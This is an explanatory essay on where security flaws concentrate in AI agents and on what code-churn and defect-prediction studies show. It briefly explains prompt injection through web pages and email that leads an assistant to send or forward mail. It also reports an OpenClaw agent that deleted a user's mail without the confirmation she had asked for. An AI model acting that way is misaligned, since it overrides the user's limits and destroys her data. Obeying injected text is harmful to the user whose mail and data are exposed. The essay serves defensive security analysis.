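# Where vulnerabilities concentrate when AI agent features are added quickly

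## What is being asked: code changes, vulnerabilities and agent failures

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and software carries them out through tools. Companies sell agents that write code, answer customers and sort email, and they quickly add features such as web browsing and calendar access. Any new feature can introduce a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break the system's security rules. Developers cannot examine every part of a fast-changing product with equal care, so it helps to know where vulnerabilities are likely to be.

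In ordinary programs, new or frequently changed code tends to contain more bugs than code that programmers leave alone, which partly answers the question of where vulnerabilities concentrate. It is less clear whether this holds for agents, which read text from strangers while they have access to the user's files and passwords, and which sometimes do harm even when no line of code is faulty.

### The parts of an agent

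A language model by itself only turns text into text. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, call the software around the model a "harness". The harness sends the model a prompt, carries out the action specified in the reply, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the process. Performance depends heavily on how well the harness does this. On one set of 50 mobile-programming tasks, the same model scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another, though the comparison did not equalise computing budgets.

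An assistant that reads a user's inbox and drafts replies has tools, which are the operations that the harness offers to the model, such as searching the mailbox, opening a message or sending one. Its memory carries information between steps or sessions. Permission checks decide which actions run automatically, which wait for the user's approval and which never run. Sending is an obvious candidate for approval, and *Claude can help manage your email inbox, but there are some risks* (Egbon, 2026) warns users of Anthropic's assistant against waiving it. A sandbox limits the files, programs and network addresses that the agent's actions can reach. Gertler and colleagues treat permissions and sandboxing separately because either can fail while the other works. For example, an agent confined to a single folder can still wipe that folder without asking.

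Most products also let outsiders extend the agent. A connector links it to another service, such as a calendar or a database. A plugin is a package of added functions, and one common type, the skill, is mostly written instructions for a class of tasks. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes tools, which expose operations, from skills, which describe how to use them for a kind of task, and protocols, which set the rules by which both work across system boundaries.

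The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connectors. In MCP's *Architecture* (2026), the agent product is the host. It creates one client for each server it connects to, and the servers offer tools or data. The host enforces the security policy and obtains the user's consent. The designers wanted servers to be very easy to build and hosts to be able to combine many of them, so a product can gain a new capability with little change to its own source code.

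OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine, has all these parts and a few more. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes seven components: adapters for messaging services such as Telegram and Slack, a central gateway that routes and authenticates messages, a system for plugins and skills, the runtime that contains the loop, a memory system, the external model, and a privileged process that executes commands on the computer. OpenClaw puts the text of an installed skill into the prompt at the start of a session and treats it as trusted instructions, no matter who wrote it.

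Suppose the developers of the email assistant give it a browser, so that it can follow a link and check a delivery date. The new tool may be only a few thousand lines long, but it lets text from any website into the prompt. That text may contain a prompt injection, which is text written by an outsider that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Email already carried this risk, since anyone can send an email to the assistant's user, and *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists webpages, documents and emails together as content that an attacker may control. The browser adds far more such content. It also gives private data a new way out, because a web request can carry it to a stranger's server. The attack surface, the set of places where an outsider can send data into a system or get data out, has grown in both directions. Any web page can now cause the assistant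 to send mail if the model follows instructions in it, even though nobody has edited the code that sends mail.

### Three kinds of failure

Some flaws in agent products do not involve the model. Open WebUI, a chat interface that people host on their own servers, had a flaw that let an ordinary request write a file outside the intended folder. Programmers have made this mistake, known as path traversal, for decades. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls such cases LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities (LLM stands for large language model) because they occur in software built around models and require no action by a model.

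An LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability is one that an attacker can exploit only if a language model takes part. Ma and colleagues give the example of Langroid, a framework for building agents. One of its document-reading agents passed model-written expressions to a function that evaluates text as code. An attacker who could induce the model to write a malicious expression could therefore run commands on the host computer. A programmer can fix the faulty line, which passes model output to a dangerous operation without checking it. Such flaws are a small minority of the recorded vulnerabilities in AI software.

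A behavioural failure is a harmful action by an agent whose code works as written. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to an email inbox and told it to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting mail without confirming. According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Yue had already tried the agent on a small test mailbox, and had to run to the computer after failing to stop the deletions by phone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records Yue's explanation that the agent lost the instruction during context compaction, when the harness shortens a long history to fit the model's input limit.

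The incident could fairly be called a design weakness, although nothing in either account suggests an attacker or a bug in the usual sense. The instruction to confirm was only text in the prompt, and Gertler and colleagues point out that such text is guidance, not an enforced rule. If the harness itself had carried out an approval check, compaction could not have removed it.

Behavioural failures are also hard to separate from LLM-in-the-loop vulnerabilities. If text on a webpage causes the email assistant to forward an invoice to a stranger, every tool may have worked as its programmers intended. Ma and colleagues nevertheless count as vulnerabilities some cases in which the model selects a tool or fills in its arguments for a privileged action. Whether such an event enters a vulnerability database therefore depends partly on whether the developers see something to patch. This affects any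 test of the bug-and-change rule, because a history of code edits can only point to failures that have a location in the code.

### Change, age and trust boundaries

Code churn is the amount of code that programmers add, change or delete in a component over a period. Version control systems, which store a program's past versions, compute it by comparing two versions of a file. If programmers change 450 lines of a 3,000-line connector, the churn is 450 lines. Researchers often divide churn by the component's size or another measure to get relative churn; dividing by size gives 15% in this example. Code age is the time since someone wrote or last changed a line or file. The two measures overlap, but an old file can still have high churn, since a file created five years ago may consist almost entirely of lines written last week.

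Both measures are used in defect prediction, the practice of estimating which components contain the most undiscovered bugs so that testers can start there. Nagappan and Ball, in *Use of Relative Code Churn Measures to Predict System Defect Density* (2005), note that a company cannot measure a product's reliability in the field until the product is finished, when repairs are expensive. Change history is available much earlier. They hypothesized that code that changes many times before release will have more defects after release than code that changes less over the same period. Researchers judge such predictions by precision, the share of flagged components that are flawed, and recall, the share of flawed components that the method flags.

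Code churn doesn't capture some important changes to an agent product. A new skill can be a page of English, a new MCP server may live in someone else's repository, and switching models may alter only one line of configuration. Each can change what the agent does, or what an attacker can reach through it, while the product's measured churn stays near zero.

Security engineers diagram the product's data flows and mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests from a less trusted source reach a more trusted part of the system. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* gives the line between the public internet and a private network as an example. It advises that calls across a boundary often need authentication and that data may need checking or blocking. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three main boundaries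 in OpenClaw: where user input enters the agent core, where the core hands work to tools and skills, and where the agent reaches out over the network. Design reviewers work from such a diagram, while red-teamers attack the running system as an adversary would. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with its developers.

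### What "concentrate" can mean

The claim that vulnerabilities concentrate in one part of a product can refer to the raw count of flaws, defect density (known defects per thousand lines of code), severity, or the number of flaws found per hour of searching. Invented figures for the email assistant show how much these measures can differ.

| Component | Lines of code | Known flaws | Flaws per 1,000 lines | Critical flaws | Hours of search | Flaws per 100 hours |
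|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent core | 40,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 400 | 5 |
| Browser tool | 5,000 | 8 | 1.6 | 2 | 200 | 4 |
| Permission checks | 2,000 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 50 | 6 |
| Calendar connector | 3,000 | 4 | 1.3 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The agent core has the most flaws, the browser tool the highest density and the permission checks the most critical flaws. The calendar connector looks harmless by all three measures, but the few people who examined it found more flaws per hour there than in any other component. The right ranking depends on the decision. A manager estimating the repair workload needs the number of flaws, while a red team with a week for testing needs to know how many flaws it would find in the next hour. Even the last column gives only the average for past hours.

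Published findings differ in whether they measure the number of bugs or their density, and their wording often obscures this. *When Agents Fail* (2026) ranks the agent core as the most bug-prone component by its share of bugs, but that share is weak evidence of high bug density if the core is also the largest component. In Fenton and Ohlsson's case study of two releases of a large commercial system, lines of code predicted the number of faults in a module reasonably well but the density of faults very poorly, according to the summary in *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* (1999).

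Another finding from the same study has not held up well. Almost all the faults that testers discovered before release were in modules that later had almost no failures in use, which suggested that a high fault density before release was more likely a sign of thorough testing than of poor code. FORRT's *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, reports that both later studies found the same modules to be fault-prone before and after release. The caution about testing still applies, because a count of known flaws always depends to some degree on how hard people looked.

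### Recent change, exposure or search effort

Suppose that, a few months after the assistant gets its browser, most of its new advisories (published notices that each describe one vulnerability) concern browsing. This has at least three possible explanations.

One possible cause is recent change, since every edit can introduce a mistake, and users and testers have had less time to notice mistakes in new code. Nagappan and Ball describe earlier work by Graves and colleagues in which the best model of a module's fault potential added up all its past changes and gave the most weight to large or recent ones. If recent change drives vulnerabilities in agents, then among components of similar size and exposure, those with more churn should have more flaws per thousand lines, and that density should fall in code that programmers leave alone. A settings screen that they rewrote in the same month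 as the browser tool should be about as buggy as that tool, even if no outsider can reach the screen.

Another explanation is exposure combined with privilege, meaning that flaws become vulnerabilities where untrusted input can reach a powerful operation. Zhang and colleagues argue that the faults in an agent's runtime are ordinary ones, such as a permission check that runs after the action it should have stopped, but that the runtime's authority makes them different. The runtime has access to the shell, the files and the stored credentials, so a missing check can let outside text trigger an action on the user's machine. If this explanation is right, vulnerabilities should cluster at trust boundaries regardless of the code's age. The rewritten settings screen would have bugs but few vulnerabilities, while the old mail-sending code could become vulnerable when the browser ships, even if nobody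 edits it. Severity should also vary between installations of identical code, and *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* does tie the severity of the risks to deployment, for example to whether a user has connected sensitive accounts or a logged-in browser session.

The last candidate explanation is search effort, the time and skill that people or tools spend looking for flaws in a component. New features attract attention, which leads to more advisories. If search effort explains the pattern, vulnerability counts should jump after audits and bug bounties, differences between components should shrink when counts are divided by hours of search, and more flaws should turn up in a neglected component as soon as somebody examines it. Attention is certainly uneven. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain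 and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that 66% dealt with attacks on the agent's inputs, such as prompt injection, and 4.7% with the layer where it acts, such as tool misuse or escape from a sandbox. They call this misaligned with real-world risk, which may well be true, but showing it would require a separate measure of where the risk lies.

Recent change, exposure and researcher attention can each be part of the explanation, but they are hardest to separate in a new feature, where all three are present. They are easier to separate in old code that a new connector has just opened to outsiders, in heavily edited code that outsiders cannot reach, or in an audit that spends equal time on every component. Behavioural failures need separate treatment because recent change can explain them only if "change" includes prompts, skills, connectors and the model as well as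 code.

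## Change history as a predictor of ordinary bugs

Nagappan and Ball tested their hypothesis about changed code by comparing the original release of Windows Server 2003 with Service Pack 1, a later bundle of updates. The code had about 45 million lines in 96,189 files, which compile into 2,465 binaries (the program and library files that a computer runs). Microsoft recorded defects by binary, so Nagappan and Ball measured change by binary too. They counted added or changed lines (which they called churned lines), deleted lines, edited files, separate edits and the weeks that files had been open for editing. They built eight ratios from these counts.

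| Measure | Formula | Correlation with defects per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | churned lines / total lines | 0.883 |
| M2 | deleted lines / total lines | 0.798 |
| M3 | churned files / all files | 0.868 |
| M4 | number of edits / churned files | 0.288 |
| M5 | weeks of editing / all files | 0.729 |
| M6 | churned and deleted lines / weeks of editing | 0.374 |
| M7 | churned lines / deleted lines | 0.288 |
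| M8 | churned and deleted lines / number of edits | 0.262 |

These are rank correlations. A value of 1 means two measures rank the binaries in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

In the earlier example, an update changes 450 lines of a 3,000-line connector, so M1 is 0.15. If the update touches three of the connector's 12 files and deletes 50 lines, M3 is 3/12 = 0.25 and M7 is 450/50 = 9. For a new browser tool, M1 and M3 are 1 because every line and file is new. M7 is undefined because no lines were deleted, so the formula divides by zero.

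Nagappan and Ball then used regression to see how much of the variation in defect density the measures explained. The plain counts explained about 5% (R² = 0.052) and the eight ratios 81% (R² = 0.811). To test whether the model could also predict defect density, they built it on 1,645 randomly chosen binaries and applied it to the other 820. Predicted and actual densities had a rank correlation of 0.929.

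M7 matters most for agent products because Nagappan and Ball meant it as a sign of new feature work, in which programmers add far more than they delete. It correlated with defect density at only 0.288, and a step-wise regression, which keeps only the predictors that improve the fit, dropped it. They attribute this to the service pack having relatively few new features. The study is therefore mainly about changes to a mature product and provides little evidence about a product that gains a new tool every few weeks. The low correlation also doesn't show that new features are safe, because M7 ignores the amount of new code. A binary with nine churned lines and one deleted line scores 9, the same as the connector.

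### Size, repairs and the 0.883 correlation

M1 and defect density are both divided by the number of lines, and that alone can make them correlate. For example, suppose two binaries each have 500 churned lines and 10 defects, but one is 1,000 lines long and the other is 100,000. M1 is 0.5 for the short binary and 0.005 for the long one, and their defect densities are 10 and 0.1 per thousand lines. Both measures are 100 times higher for the short binary, although the two differ only in length.

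The table fits this worry fairly well. The four ratios that divide by the size of the binary, in lines or files, all correlate with defect density at 0.73 or more, while the four that divide by something else stay below 0.38. M7 is in the second group, so its weak correlation may be due as much to its formula as to the scarcity of new features. But if every changed line carried the same risk, defects per line really would rise in proportion to changed lines per line, and M1 would be the right measure. The correlation alone does not establish which explanation is right.

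A later analysis of the same operating system avoids the shared denominator by using counts instead of ratios. In *Explaining Failures Using Software Dependences and Churn Metrics*, Nagappan and Ball measured the changes between Windows 2000 and Windows Server 2003 in 2,075 binaries and counted the failures in the six months after release. The number of failures correlated with the number of churned files at 0.652, edits at 0.642 and changed lines at 0.592. The data also cover the step from one major version to the next, which answers part of the objection that the earlier data came from a single service pack. But the bias now runs the other way, because large binaries tend to have both more edits and more failures, and the correlations do not control for size.

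It is even harder to tell whether change causes defects. Service packs are largely meant to fix problems, so programmers would edit binaries that were already buggy more often. Code that is hard to understand may take more attempts to get right and also contain more unnoticed mistakes. Either would produce the correlation even if the edits were harmless. Testing for causation would require comparing components that programmers edited for reasons unrelated to quality with similar ones they left alone, and neither Windows study does this.

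### Large and recent changes

Graves, Karr and colleagues took size into account in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*. They studied 1.5 million lines of a telephone switching system, divided into 80 modules that a few hundred developers had changed about 130,000 times. They used only information available at the end of March 1994 to predict where faults would appear over the next two years.

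In Graves and colleagues' model, the expected number of faults in a module was proportional to the number of past changes to it. Once the model included that number, the module's length added nothing useful, but the average age of the changes did improve the predictions. If the changes to one module were on average a year older than those to an otherwise similar module, the module with the older changes had about 36% fewer faults. Graves and colleagues had expected this because they thought code that survives for a long time is likely to be well written.

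Their best model gives each change its own weight:

fault potential of a module = sum over its changes of e^(−α × age of the change in years) × log(lines changed)

The constant α sets how quickly changes lose weight as they age. The best fit was α = 0.75, so a change from a year ago counts for e^(−0.75), or 47%, of an equally large change made today. The logarithm keeps large changes from dominating the total. Ten changes of 10 lines each contribute five times as much as a single change of 100 lines, so the model ranks a module that programmers keep adjusting above one that received the same code all at once.

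The best-fitting decay rate, α, jumped from 0.75 to 12 when Graves and colleagues predicted faults for a single year in the middle of the period. A three-month-old change keeps 83% of its weight when α is 0.75, but 5% when it is 12. They called the discrepancy troubling and suspected that the larger value was the anomaly. The evidence that recent changes matter more is therefore good, but it doesn't support any particular cut-off, such as reviewing everything from the last 90 days.

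Search effort could still explain some of this, because the data did not record how heavily each module had been tested. Graves and colleagues argued indirectly against this explanation. The faults found in a module over the previous two years predicted its later faults about as well as the combination of changes and age did. They reasoned that if heavy testing had produced the high counts, those modules should have been relatively clean afterwards. This argument assumes that testers then moved on to other modules. If they kept concentrating on the same ones, the continued testing would also keep the counts high.

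Two modules had to be left out because they did not yet exist in March 1994 and so had no history to base predictions on.

### New files and the top fifth

In *Using Static Analysis to Determine Where to Focus Dynamic Testing Effort*, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell followed an inventory system at AT&T through twelve releases over three years, while it roughly tripled in size to 476,000 lines. New files and changed files generally had substantially more faults per thousand lines than old files that nobody had changed in the previous release. The new files usually contained new functions, and the changed files usually contained repairs.

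To separate the effect of change from other influences, they fitted a model in which each characteristic of a file multiplies its expected number of faults. A changed file had about 2.9 times as many faults as an otherwise similar unchanged file. Status alone (new, changed or unchanged) explained 45.5% of the unevenness in fault counts between files, and file size alone explained 58%. The full model, which combined status and size with the release, the file type, the file's age and its earlier faults, explained 83%.

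Even within one product, the fault rate of new files varied widely by file type. New Java files had 3.4 faults per thousand lines, while new makefiles, the scripts used to build a program, had 23.1. New files in XML, a format for structured data, had 0.8.

From the third release on, Ostrand and colleagues ranked the files in each release using data from earlier ones. The top 20% of files contained between 71% and 85% of the faults later found, with an average of 80%. The method is practical because the model used only data that a test manager would have had at the time. However, the ranking favours long files, which tend to have more faults simply because they have more lines, so testers who read the top 20% of files would probably be reading well over 20% of the code.

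The results also disagree with those from the telephone switch, where length was useless once the number of changes was known. At AT&T, length was the best single predictor and the number of changes added little. Ostrand and colleagues also did not need change history from before the previous release. They suggest this may be because they predicted faults in single files over short periods, whereas Graves and colleagues used large modules and a two-year window.

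Developers found almost three quarters of the AT&T faults in their own unit tests, and only 2% were found in field use. If developers tested new files most thoroughly, some of the extra faults recorded in those files reflect the heavier testing. The fault labels were also approximate because the change records did not show which changes were repairs. The researchers counted any change to only one or two files as a repair, a rule that held up in a small sample. The counts do not separate security flaws from other bugs.

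### Scoring a single change

Just-in-time defect prediction estimates the risk of each change when a programmer submits it, so that reviewers can look at the riskiest changes before they enter the product. This helps teams that ship every day, for whom ranking files before a release is of limited use. *Revisiting Process versus Product Metrics* (Majumder, Mody and Menzies, 2020) lists suitable measures: the lines added and deleted, the file's length before the change, the number of directories and subsystems the change touches, the time since the previous change and the programmer's experience.

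A predictor learns from past changes labelled as harmful or harmless. Majumder and colleagues found repairs by searching the descriptions of changes for words such as "bug", "fix" and "crash", then used an algorithm called SZZ to trace each repair back to the change that had introduced the problem. This tracing is weakest for omissions. If a repair adds a missing permission check, there may be no faulty line to trace, and the change that should have included the check may not be labelled harmful. This limitation matters for agents because a missing check can be enough to create a vulnerability.

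*The Repeat Offenders* (2025) points out another limit, which is that measures from change history are not available immediately after someone writes a piece of code. File rankings based on past edits therefore have little data on a browser tool in its first week. Just-in-time prediction partly overcomes this limit because it uses the programmer's record and the size and spread of the change that introduces the tool, which are all known at once. It would still score a one-line switch to a different model as trivial.

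### Change history against properties of the code

Process metrics measure how people changed a program, while product metrics describe the code as it stands, such as its length or how deeply its conditions are nested. Majumder and colleagues compared the two on 722,471 changes from 700 Java projects on GitHub. Earlier comparisons had used at most 21 projects. The best method had a median recall of 98% with process metrics and 44% with product metrics. Its median AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen buggy item above a randomly chosen clean one, was 95% with process metrics and 54% with product metrics. Guessing gives 50%. Adding product metrics to process metrics brought no improvement.

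Part of the reason is that a file's length and structure change little from release to release, so a model built on them keeps flagging the same files. Among files that had been buggy in earlier releases but were clean in the test release, models using product metrics still flagged about 80%, while models using process metrics flagged almost none.

The 98% is probably inflated, though, because the data include both the buggy version of each file and the repaired version, labelled clean. The two copies will often be nearly identical in length and complexity, so their product metrics barely differ, but their process metrics do differ because the repair is itself another change. A reviewer instead has to pick out the buggy files among many unrelated ones.

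Process metrics also lost their clear lead when the comparison accounted for reading time. Majumder and colleagues calculated the share of bugs a developer would find by following each model's ranking through the first 20% of the lines, and saw no significant difference between the two kinds of metric. This matters to anyone with a fixed amount of time for review. *Evaluating Defect Prediction Approaches*, by D'Ambros, Lanza and Robbes, describes earlier work that tested the simple rule that the largest files are the buggiest. The rule did well on conventional scores but much worse once effort was counted. The paper also cites a smaller comparison in which process metrics kept their advantage on an effort-based measure, so the evidence is mixed.

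The most recent study concerns Python, in which many mistakes appear only when the program runs. De Rosa and Liguori (2026), in *Will It Break in Production?*, collected more than 4,000 faults, about half of which had escaped testing and reached users. Their best models recognised 85% to 90% of the escaped faults. The most informative measures were age, churn, developer activity, and the size of classes and files. The models predict whether testing will miss a known fault, which is a narrower question than the older studies addressed. A component could have many bugs even if few of them escape testing.

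The gain over a crude rule also looks modest. De Rosa and Liguori report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.71 to 0.73. If half the faults in a test set are escapes, labelling every fault an escape gives an F1 of 0.67. Age is also a problematic predictor because one rule labelled a fault as caught before release if its repair came before the project's first stable version, which made young code more likely to get that label by definition.

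*An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to be cautious about such numbers in general. It checked a random sample of 101 papers, from an estimated 1,585 published between 2019 and 2023, for nine kinds of problem, such as failing to test a model on data not used to train it. It found 427 problems, and only one paper had none. Almost half the papers gave too little information for others to repeat the work easily. The link between change and bugs is much more credible than any single accuracy figure, because it has appeared in a telephone switch, an operating system, an inventory system and hundreds of open-source projects.

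The exact formula generalises less well across projects. When Majumder and colleagues ranked the process metrics by importance in five randomly chosen projects, the order was very different from the one for all 700. D'Ambros and colleagues compared prediction methods on five open-source systems and described their attempt to generalise across contexts and learning algorithms as partially unsuccessful. They also cite experiments in which a model trained on one project predicted poorly for another, even within the same domain. The developers of the email assistant could reasonably assume that heavily edited files are more likely to contain bugs, but they could not reuse weights fitted to Windows or a telephone switch. They would have to estimate the weights from their own product's history, which would be very limited if the product were only a few months old.

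## Do the same measures find security flaws?

The studies of Windows, the telephone switch and the AT&T inventory system counted bugs of every kind, of which vulnerabilities are a small and unusual subset. Users notice an ordinary bug because the program crashes or gives a wrong answer, but a program with a vulnerability may do everything its users want. In *Do Bugs Foreshadow Vulnerabilities?*, Camilo, Meneely and Nagappan describe vulnerabilities as too much functionality, and other bugs as wrong or missing functionality. For example, a setting that lets everyone read a folder causes the owner no trouble until a stranger reads the files.

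Shin and Williams point out in *Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?* that attackers search for vulnerabilities deliberately, while bugs come to light in normal use. Attackers have the most reason to search code that handles outside data or protects something valuable, and security researchers probably look in similar places. A model that predicts vulnerabilities therefore has fewer examples to learn from than one that predicts bugs, and those examples partly reflect where people chose to look.

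### Firefox and the Linux kernel

In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, Shin, Meneely and colleagues tested 28 measures on two large open-source programs, the Firefox browser and Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel. The measures described each file's size and complexity, its churn, and the developers who had worked on it. A file counted as vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release. Fewer than 1.4% of the files in either program met this definition.

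Individual Firefox releases had too few vulnerabilities to learn from, so the researchers merged them in groups of three. They trained each model on three groups and tested it on the next one, which is close to how a developer would use it. They had only one release of the kernel, so they tested the models on randomly chosen parts of it. They aimed to find at least 70% of the vulnerable files while wrongly flagging fewer than 25% of the clean ones.

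Models that combined all three kinds of measure found over 80% of the vulnerable files in both programs and stayed under the 25% limit, although the results varied between Firefox releases. Churn measures alone did about as well. In Firefox, the number of edits to a file met the target by itself in all 80 tests. It was less reliable in the kernel, where the number of developers who had changed a file was the only single measure that met the target in more than half the tests, and models that used only complexity never met it. Change history therefore helps predict vulnerabilities as well as bugs, and in both cases it does better than code structure.

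However, fewer than 5% of the flagged files were vulnerable. For one Firefox release, the combined model flagged 24% of about 11,000 files, or 2,640. Shin and colleagues calculated that a security engineer would need more than seven years to inspect them at one file a day. The flagged files also tended to be long. Across the Firefox releases, models based on change history flagged 17% to 26% of the files, but these files contained 49% to 65% of the code.

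### Why most flagged files are clean

A false positive rate of 25% means that the model flags a quarter of the clean files. Readers can easily mistake this for a quarter of the flagged files being clean, which would be a far better result.

Suppose a product has 1,000 files, of which 10 are vulnerable. A model with 80% recall finds 8 of them. With a false positive rate of 25%, it also flags about 247 of the 990 clean files. Reviewers receive a list of about 255 files, of which 8 are vulnerable, so the precision is about 3%. In general:

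precision = (recall × share vulnerable) / (recall × share vulnerable + false positive rate × share clean)

If 200 of the 1,000 files contained the kind of flaw reviewers were looking for, the same model would find 160 of them and flag 200 clean files, for a precision of 44%. With only 10 vulnerable files, it could flag at most 8 clean files and still reach 50% precision, which is a false positive rate below 1%.

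The model is still useful. Reviewers would find one vulnerable file in every 100 if they picked files at random, and one in every 32 if they worked through the list. That is about three times as many vulnerable files for the same number reviewed, though the gain per line of code is smaller if the listed files are long.

Shin and Williams checked whether the rarity of vulnerable files explains the low precision. In Firefox 2.0, 20% of the files had known bugs and 3% had known vulnerabilities. Their model for finding buggy files had a precision of 47%. It flagged 92% of the vulnerable files, but only 9% of the files it flagged were vulnerable. They then relabelled randomly chosen buggy files as clean until buggy files were as rare as vulnerable ones. The precision for bugs fell sharply, while recall barely changed. At equal rarity, their model for vulnerabilities did better than the one for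 bugs.

This suggests that vulnerabilities are at least as closely linked to these measures as ordinary bugs are. The median clean file had no edits in the year before the release, the median buggy file had 4 and the median vulnerable file had 11. But the vulnerable files were also longer, with a median of 363 lines against 193 for buggy files and 33 for clean ones, so some of the extra edits may reflect length. Shin and Williams add that some false alarms may be real vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, in which case the true precision is higher.

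The same problem affects models that score each change as a programmer submits it. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) compares tests on roughly equal numbers of vulnerable and safe changes with tests on realistic proportions. The realistic data had one vulnerable change for every 17 safe ones in FFmpeg, a video-processing program, and one for every 127 in Linux. On this data, the models' area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly their average precision across all levels of recall, was 89% to 98% lower.

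That fall overstates how much worse the models did, because random guessing would also score about 90% lower on FFmpeg and 98% lower on Linux. Guessing scores about the share of changes that are vulnerable. The best model scored 0.134 on FFmpeg and 0.031 on Linux, compared with about 0.056 and 0.008 for guessing. These scores are two to four times as high as chance, an advantage similar to the one in the example of 1,000 files. Two models that had done best on the balanced data scored 0.005 on Linux, no better than chance.

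### Few false alarms but many misses in Windows

Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, tested the standard measures on Windows Vista, which had more than 40 million lines of code and 66 publicly recorded vulnerabilities by April 2009. The number of vulnerabilities in a binary had a rank correlation of 0.254 with its churned lines and 0.279 with its number of edits. Both are less than half the corresponding correlations for failures of all kinds in Windows Server 2003. On Vista, file length correlated with vulnerabilities as strongly as churn did, at 0.281.

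The correlations drop partly because nearly every binary has zero vulnerabilities. Those binaries all tie for last place, and no measure can correlate strongly with a ranking that has so many ties. If 5% of the binaries had one vulnerability each and a measure ranked those binaries at the top, the rank correlation would be only about 0.38. The low correlations are therefore weak evidence that churn matters less for security than for reliability.

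In the prediction tests, the model based on churn had a median precision of 67%, meaning that two out of three binaries it flagged were vulnerable. Its precision ranged from 17% to 100% across random splits of the data. Recall was poor for every set of standard measures, and even the model that used all of them found only about one in five vulnerable binaries.

The Firefox result was different, with high recall and very low precision. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers trained their models. Shin and colleagues removed clean files from the training data until half the files were vulnerable, so their model flagged any file that resembled the vulnerable ones more than the clean ones. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the real proportions, so their model flagged only the few binaries that it rated more likely than not to be vulnerable. A team can get either behaviour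 by changing the threshold for flagging, but neither study achieved high precision and high recall together.

Microsoft's product teams adopted models that predict bugs but not models that predict vulnerabilities. To find out why, Morrison, Herzig and colleagues repeated the Vista method on two releases of Windows (*Challenges with Applying Vulnerability Prediction Models*, 2015). Their result for binaries was almost the same as the Vista result. But a binary often has more than a million lines, so knowing that one is probably vulnerable tells a reviewer little about where to look. Engineers wanted predictions for source files, but those predictions were worse.

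| Study | What the model flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin and colleagues | Firefox and Linux files | over 80% | under 5% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, churn only | Vista binaries | at most about 20% | 67% |
| Morrison and colleagues | Windows binaries | about 20% | about 75% |
| Morrison and colleagues | Windows source files | under 20% | under 50% |

A short list with good precision is still useful to reviewers as a starting point. The binary that a Vista model ranked highest was vulnerable in 63% to 84% of the tests, depending on the measures used. But reviewers who treated the binaries further down as safe would miss most of the vulnerable ones.

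### What a component does and who can reach it

Zimmermann and colleagues got better recall on Vista by using dependencies instead of change history. They listed the other binaries that each binary used, and trained a model to recognise the combinations typical of vulnerable binaries. Recall doubled to 40%, with a precision of 60%. They suggest that dependencies indicate a binary's purpose. Binaries that connect to the internet, for example, share certain dependencies and are more likely to have vulnerabilities.

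Researchers had earlier tried the same approach on Mozilla, the code base from which Firefox grew. In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components*, Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues found that 13 of the 14 components that imported one file had needed security repairs. The four components with the most security advisories all dealt with scripting, which crosses a trust boundary because it lets untrusted websites run programs on the user's machine. Unlike its change history, a component's imports are available as soon as someone writes it.

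In *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces*, Theisen, Herzig and colleagues tried to measure exposure more directly. When a program crashes, the operating system can record a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running. If a user's action led to the crash, users can reach the code in that list, and an attacker may be able to reach it too. The researchers collected traces from Windows 8, discarded crashes caused by hardware faults, and counted every binary in the remaining traces as part of the attack surface.

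| Source of the crashes | Share of binaries | Share of known vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applications | 40.2% | 66.7% |
| Windows kernel | 7.1% | 40.6% |
| Fuzzing (tests with random or malformed input) | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Applications and kernel together | 48.4% | 94.6% |

The other 51.6% of the binaries contained only 5.4% of the known vulnerabilities, so an average binary on the attack surface had about 19 times as many as an average binary outside it. But the combined list saves only a modest amount of work, because reviewers would still have to check almost half of the Windows binaries. The list from kernel crashes was much shorter, but it missed more than half of the vulnerabilities.

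Crash records reflect more than exposure. Code appears in them only when it fails, so they also pick out buggy code, and a large or heavily used binary has more chances to appear. Some of the crashes may even have been symptoms of the vulnerabilities the method was supposed to find, especially crashes from fuzzing, which is meant to expose security flaws. Search effort is another possible explanation, since attackers and testers are more likely to find flaws in code they can reach. Theisen and colleagues acknowledge that relying on known vulnerabilities may bias the result.

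The published figures don't show whether exposure predicts vulnerabilities better than churn. In Firefox, the 24% of files flagged by the combined model of Shin and colleagues contained 89% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 94.6% in 48.4% of the binaries in Windows. The Firefox result looks better, but the two aren't directly comparable because the products differ and one result counts files while the other counts binaries.

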